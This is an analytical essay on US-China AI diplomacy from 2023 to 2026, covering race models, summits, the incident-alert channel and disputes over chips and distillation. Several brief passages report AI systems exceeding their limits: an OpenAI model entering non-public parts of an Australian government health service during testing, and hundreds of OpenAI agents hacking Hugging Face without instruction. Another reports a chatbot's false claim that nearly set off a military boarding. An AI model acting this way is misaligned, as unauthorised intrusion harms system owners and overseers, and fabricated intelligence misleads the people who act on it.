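Many critics of cooperation think that the two governments understand each other well enough and have conflicting interests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts this in a formula. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number measuring the intensity of the rivalry:

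security of country *i* = *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ

In the model, if safety work slows progress, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum whatever they believe about each other. This conclusion depends on the model's formula having no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries. The term is missing because the model treats strategic defeat as immediate and the loss of control as a more distant problem. Anyone who accepts that ordering should expect a race, but a government that feared losing control of its own AI as much as it feared its rival would not accept it.

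In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept a different ordering and model the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, the United States considers a decisive Chinese military advantage and an uncontrolled superintelligence equally bad. That assumption matters a great deal, and many American officials would probably reject it. Some would rate Chinese dominance as worse, and others think loss of control is very unlikely.

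The most detailed attempt to find out when each game applies is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Their model has a leading country and a lagging one, each of which either pauses or races. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how large the leader's advantage is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. They find four possible situations:

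- **Safe harmony.** Both countries fear catastrophe so much that each pauses for its own sake.
- **Trust.** Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the assurance game.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Preemption.** Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, so both race.

Correcting a misreading of the rival helps mainly in the trust situation. Preemption is most likely when the two rivals are nearly level, and Chinese and American models are now uncomfortably close. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited, even though two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, believe that an American pause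 would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and cite Alibaba's roadmap.

Another objection would hold even if both governments read each other perfectly. Patell and Guest, who studied how the United States could reassure its rivals, argue that knowing a government's present intentions is not enough. Powerful AI could let a government break its promises with little consequence, which they call the power shift problem, and the people in office or their aims can change, which they call the type shift problem. Beijing might correctly believe that today's American president has no wish to threaten the Chinese state and still fear a successor with far more powerful AI. Patell and Guest think reassurance may still work in practice, because a rival that doubts anyone could gain such an advantage needs less convincing.

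Jervis came to a similar view of the Cold War. He thought greater understanding could have eased the arms race after the mid-1960s and led to a European settlement sooner. But he also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but can't get that safety because of shifting power, new technology or what each needs in order to feel secure. In that situation, there are no missed opportunities for radically better relations. He concluded that Stalin would have been extremely difficult to reassure, partly because Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home.

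These objections weaken the fourth premise most. They also suggest that misjudging the technology may matter more than misreading the rival, because the payoffs depend on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. Two governments that understood each other perfectly would still race if both underestimated that danger. Roussel and colleagues think concern about it is growing and cite open letters from scientists and polls of Americans, but neither is good evidence of what China's leaders believe.

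## Official US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The diplomatic record gives limited support to the view that the two countries' wrong beliefs about each other were the main obstacle to safety cooperation. If they were, officials should have rejected proposals because they doubted that the other side cared about safety, and agreements should have followed better understanding. But the two governments agreed on a few narrow points while their opinion of each other was poor, and their open disagreements were mostly about chips, copied models and who should write the rules.

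| Meeting | For the United States | For China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Joint declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials from the National Security Council and State Department | Foreign ministry officials, with the CAC and other agencies | No joint statement |
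| Lima, November 2024 | President Biden | President Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice President Vance | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | A statement that China signed and the United States did not |
| Beijing, May 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | An AI dialogue, which only China announced |
| New York, September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang | A promise to keep talking |
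| Washington, September 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major military decisions |

### From Bletchley to Lima

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the Bletchley summit although some members of his party objected. In the summit's declaration, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI, an argument China often makes against American technology controls. On the second day the United States, Britain and several other governments agreed with leading companies to test new models before release. China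 was not part of that agreement, so the summit produced no joint US-China plan for reducing the danger.

Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials took six months to arrange the first round, which was held in Geneva. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main place for making rules. Each government published its own account, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

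Neither account suggests that one delegation had misunderstood the other. Washington treated its chip controls as a non-negotiable security measure, and Beijing treated them as its main grievance. Both positions were public and known to both sides.

The two governments could support each other's texts when these were non-binding, as with two UN General Assembly resolutions in 2024. In March the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored.

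The Lima statement came closer to a real commitment. Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said so, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same that May. Xi gave up little by agreeing, since nobody supposed that China was about to let software launch missiles, and the statement included no inspections. Agreeing also required very little trust. Beijing had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but still agreed to this point four months later.

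### Paris and Beijing

At the Paris summit, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text did too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. The race story predicts that China would be the one to refuse. But the statement imposed no duties, and China gains influence among poorer countries by signing such texts, so its signature is weak evidence that it would restrain its own laboratories.

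Official contact on AI then lapsed for more than a year. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the leaders said surprisingly little about AI and chips when they met in Beijing in May 2026, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined Trump's delegation at the last minute. Afterwards, the Chinese government announced a bilateral AI dialogue without giving a date, and the US government made no matching announcement. Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had replied by bringing up American attacks on China.

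The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) argues that they did so because Washington came home with deals to advertise, Beijing came home with a doctrine, and both found the ambiguity useful. If that is right, at least some of the misunderstanding between the two governments is deliberate, and better translation would not resolve that part.

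Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that China hawks in the administration worked to undercut the case for a warmer relationship with Beijing in the weeks before the summit. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" misconduct.

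### New York and Washington

On 17 July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. News of a planned AI dialogue came out four days later. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators concluded Trump wanted the dialogue because he feared Beijing was winning the AI race. They were probably wrong, since outside assessments still put American models some months ahead. Their interpretation did not keep Beijing from the talks, and it may have made the invitation easier to accept.

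Bessent and He met on 20 September. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Li Chenggang called the talks "not bad". Chinese officials listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

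Six days later both governments announced that they had accepted it in outline. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported.

The two governments did not settle on a common name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report on the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence", as did the Chinese foreign ministry two days later. The difference could matter in an emergency, because an official who took the American term literally could conclude that the channel covers only systems that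 do not exist yet.

Each government also said what it had not conceded. Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). When a foreign journalist asked whether China had adopted the narrower American approach, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. The question was fair, because a two-country alert line with no rules attached is much closer to what Washington wanted than to the broad, UN-centred system Beijing had been asking for since 2023.

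### A cargo ship near Iran

One possible reason for the agreement is a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. According to CNN, an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report contained the false claim that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

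CNN's story on the 18th can't have started the dialogue, because the plan for it had been in the news since July. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the talks, infers from the order of the dates that the story led to the talks on the 20th and the agreement on the 26th. American officials who knew of the episode in the spring may still have had it in mind when they proposed the alert system.

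The episode is still the best illustration of what an incident channel could do. The problem was that an analyst trusted a false sentence about a ship, not that anyone misjudged China's values. A call to Beijing or the shipping company might have exposed the error sooner.

### The round planned for November

Bessent set out the American agenda in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the planned dialogue mentioned neither testing nor human control.

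Nine days later Trump and Xi met for an hour at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control, and that Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back.

The one reported result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the start of a war. Both governments published the 2024 nuclear commitment themselves,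 whereas the evidence for this agreement is an American minister's television interview. Human involvement also offers limited reassurance, because humans were involved in the cargo ship affair from the beginning.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate round in November. The governments had announced no date for one by the 17th. On the 24th, five days after the leaders met, a picture caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. It accompanied a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the Shenzhen meeting was the promised exchange, it produced a principle about armies, but neither government has disclosed any outcome on testing models or on how the incident channel would work.

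### What would count as an incident

Neither government has said who would respond on the channel, what each side would have to report or how the other should respond to a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

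OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and testing. Australia is an American ally, but if the service had belonged to the Chinese government, its security staff would have seen an American system breaking in and had no way of telling whether anyone had ordered it.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November round to settle what counts as a major risk, fix which incidents each side must report and how fast, and bring more countries into the discussion. It also called for consequences if a side fails to report. Bessent had presented the channel as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty, so the Chinese commentary asked for firmer obligations than the American government did.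 The request came from one semi-official account and didn't commit Beijing to anything, but it doesn't fit the belief that Beijing will accept no limits.

The United States may have trouble carrying out its side of the alert system. No federal law requires developers to report dangerous failures promptly, and California usually allows 15 days. A White House official could not warn Beijing about a failure that OpenAI had not yet disclosed. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a related point from Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, that the plan leaves out the private companies.

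The two countries' older hotlines have a poor record too. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Refusing a call can be a way of showing anger, and some Chinese strategists think that crisis lines mainly let the Americans take more risks near China's coast. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency. This seems sensible, since a line that officials use every month is harder to ignore.

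Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. His view is consistent with what the assurance game implies about incident warnings.

### Why trade officials handled AI

In 2024 the US delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's included the CAC, which tests chatbots. In 2026 the US treasury secretary and trade representative held the talks with a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy and a Chinese trade negotiator. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September discussion as part of the "consultations on economic and trade issues".

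Neither government has explained the choice of channel, but the most likely reason is that this was the one that worked. Bessent and He already met regularly to manage the tariff truce, both had direct access to their presidents, and Trump wanted agreements he could announce. Chinese officials have long wanted to discuss American technology controls as a trade matter, so they had little reason to object.

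The arrangement has drawbacks. None of the four principals is responsible for testing models or for military AI. CAISI, the American testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, was not part of the talks and differed with Bessent on chip restrictions. A dialogue tied to the tariff truce may also suffer if the truce does. The truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders extended it only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

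Controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment are the subject that belongs most naturally in a trade channel, but Greer said they were not part of the talks in New York. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had raised the controls and the Americans would not discuss them. Agreeing in advance to leave them aside let the officials discuss other subjects, and probably explains part of the progress in September.

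### Disputes that better understanding would not remove

Washington has said openly that it wants to stay ahead, so the dispute over chip controls is not a misunderstanding. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had curtailed remote access, and that China was ordering few of the second-tier H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it wanted to build its own. If he is right, selling a few more chips would not settle the dispute, because Beijing wants to stop depending on American permission.

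The other dispute is about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. It saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the work.

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. Beijing called the accusation "groundless". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation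 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Better information could settle some of this. If Chinese officials didn't know about the campaigns, the American agencies have misread them. Researchers could also measure how much a model gains from distillation. But even if both sides agreed on every fact, American companies would still want to stop rivals from selling cheap imitations of products that cost billions to develop, and Chinese companies would still gain from making them.

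The two disputes also reinforce each other, even if neither side misreads the other. A company that cannot get enough chips has more reason to learn from another company's model, and each new accusation of copying gives Washington a reason to restrict chips further.

Neither dispute prevented the September agreement. China answered the accusation, and He Lifeng met Bessent twelve days later. Such disputes seem to limit how much the two governments will share more than whether they talk. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but thought distrust could hinder even those.

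### Subjects that appear in both countries' documents

Researchers have looked for easier subjects for talks by comparing the two countries' documents. In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents in their original languages. Using categories adapted from the AGORA database, they compared the risks each side named and the ways of governing AI it favoured. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the need to consult many kinds of participants, and the use of AI to improve safety.

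This is useful evidence that the two countries share some vocabulary, but it is a weaker guide to negotiation. They can use a word such as "transparency" for quite different duties. The study also came out in May 2025, too early to reflect most of Trump's policy. The subjects the governments picked in 2026 also differ from the overlapping ones it found. Incident alerts and human control of weapons concern what one country's AI might do to the other, whereas most of the overlapping subjects are domestic matters on which neither country needs the other's help.

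*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether joint research in an area could speed up dangerous abilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. By those criteria, two of the safer areas are shared protocols and ways to verify what the other side is doing with AI. Verification would also ease the problem of cheating in the assurance game.

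Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models does less well by the same criteria. A developer could use a good test of whether a model can break into a power station as a guide for training a model to do so. The two sides could more safely compare how they run tests, such as when in development they test and who sees the results, without sharing the test questions.

### What changed between Geneva and Washington

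Official views of the rival did not improve in those two years. The distillation accusation came in the summer before the September summit, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" in an essay calling for slower AI development. Two months later Bessent was still calling Chinese models "dangerous" and describing an American lead as the best defence against them. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's zero-sum outlook as the main problem. Yet the talks went no better in 2024 than in 2026, so agreement does not seem to depend on a kinder opinion of the other government.

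In 2024, the dangers that officials discussed in Geneva were mostly forecasts. In July 2026, a group of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without anyone telling them to. By September, an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any person. As models changed, the American agenda shifted from AI risk in general to cyberattacks, agents and incident alerts. That shift is the best evidence that AI capabilities shaped what the talks covered.

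It is weaker evidence that they caused the talks. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. If he had concluded that the models were too dangerous, he would probably have asked for more than an alert line.

The leaders' interests explain the timing better. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026 and needed something to announce at each, and both wanted the tariff truce to survive. Xi was hosting the APEC summit and wanted China to look like a responsible power. An AI dialogue was easy to add. Chen made a similar remark about farm trade in Shenzhen, that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy. Biden and Xi's nuclear statement also fits this explanation, since Biden had two months left in office and little time for anything larger.

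An agreement that depends on two leaders' good relationship may not outlast their time in office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. American voters will choose Trump's successor in November 2028, and nothing the two governments have published so far would oblige the next president to continue the talks.
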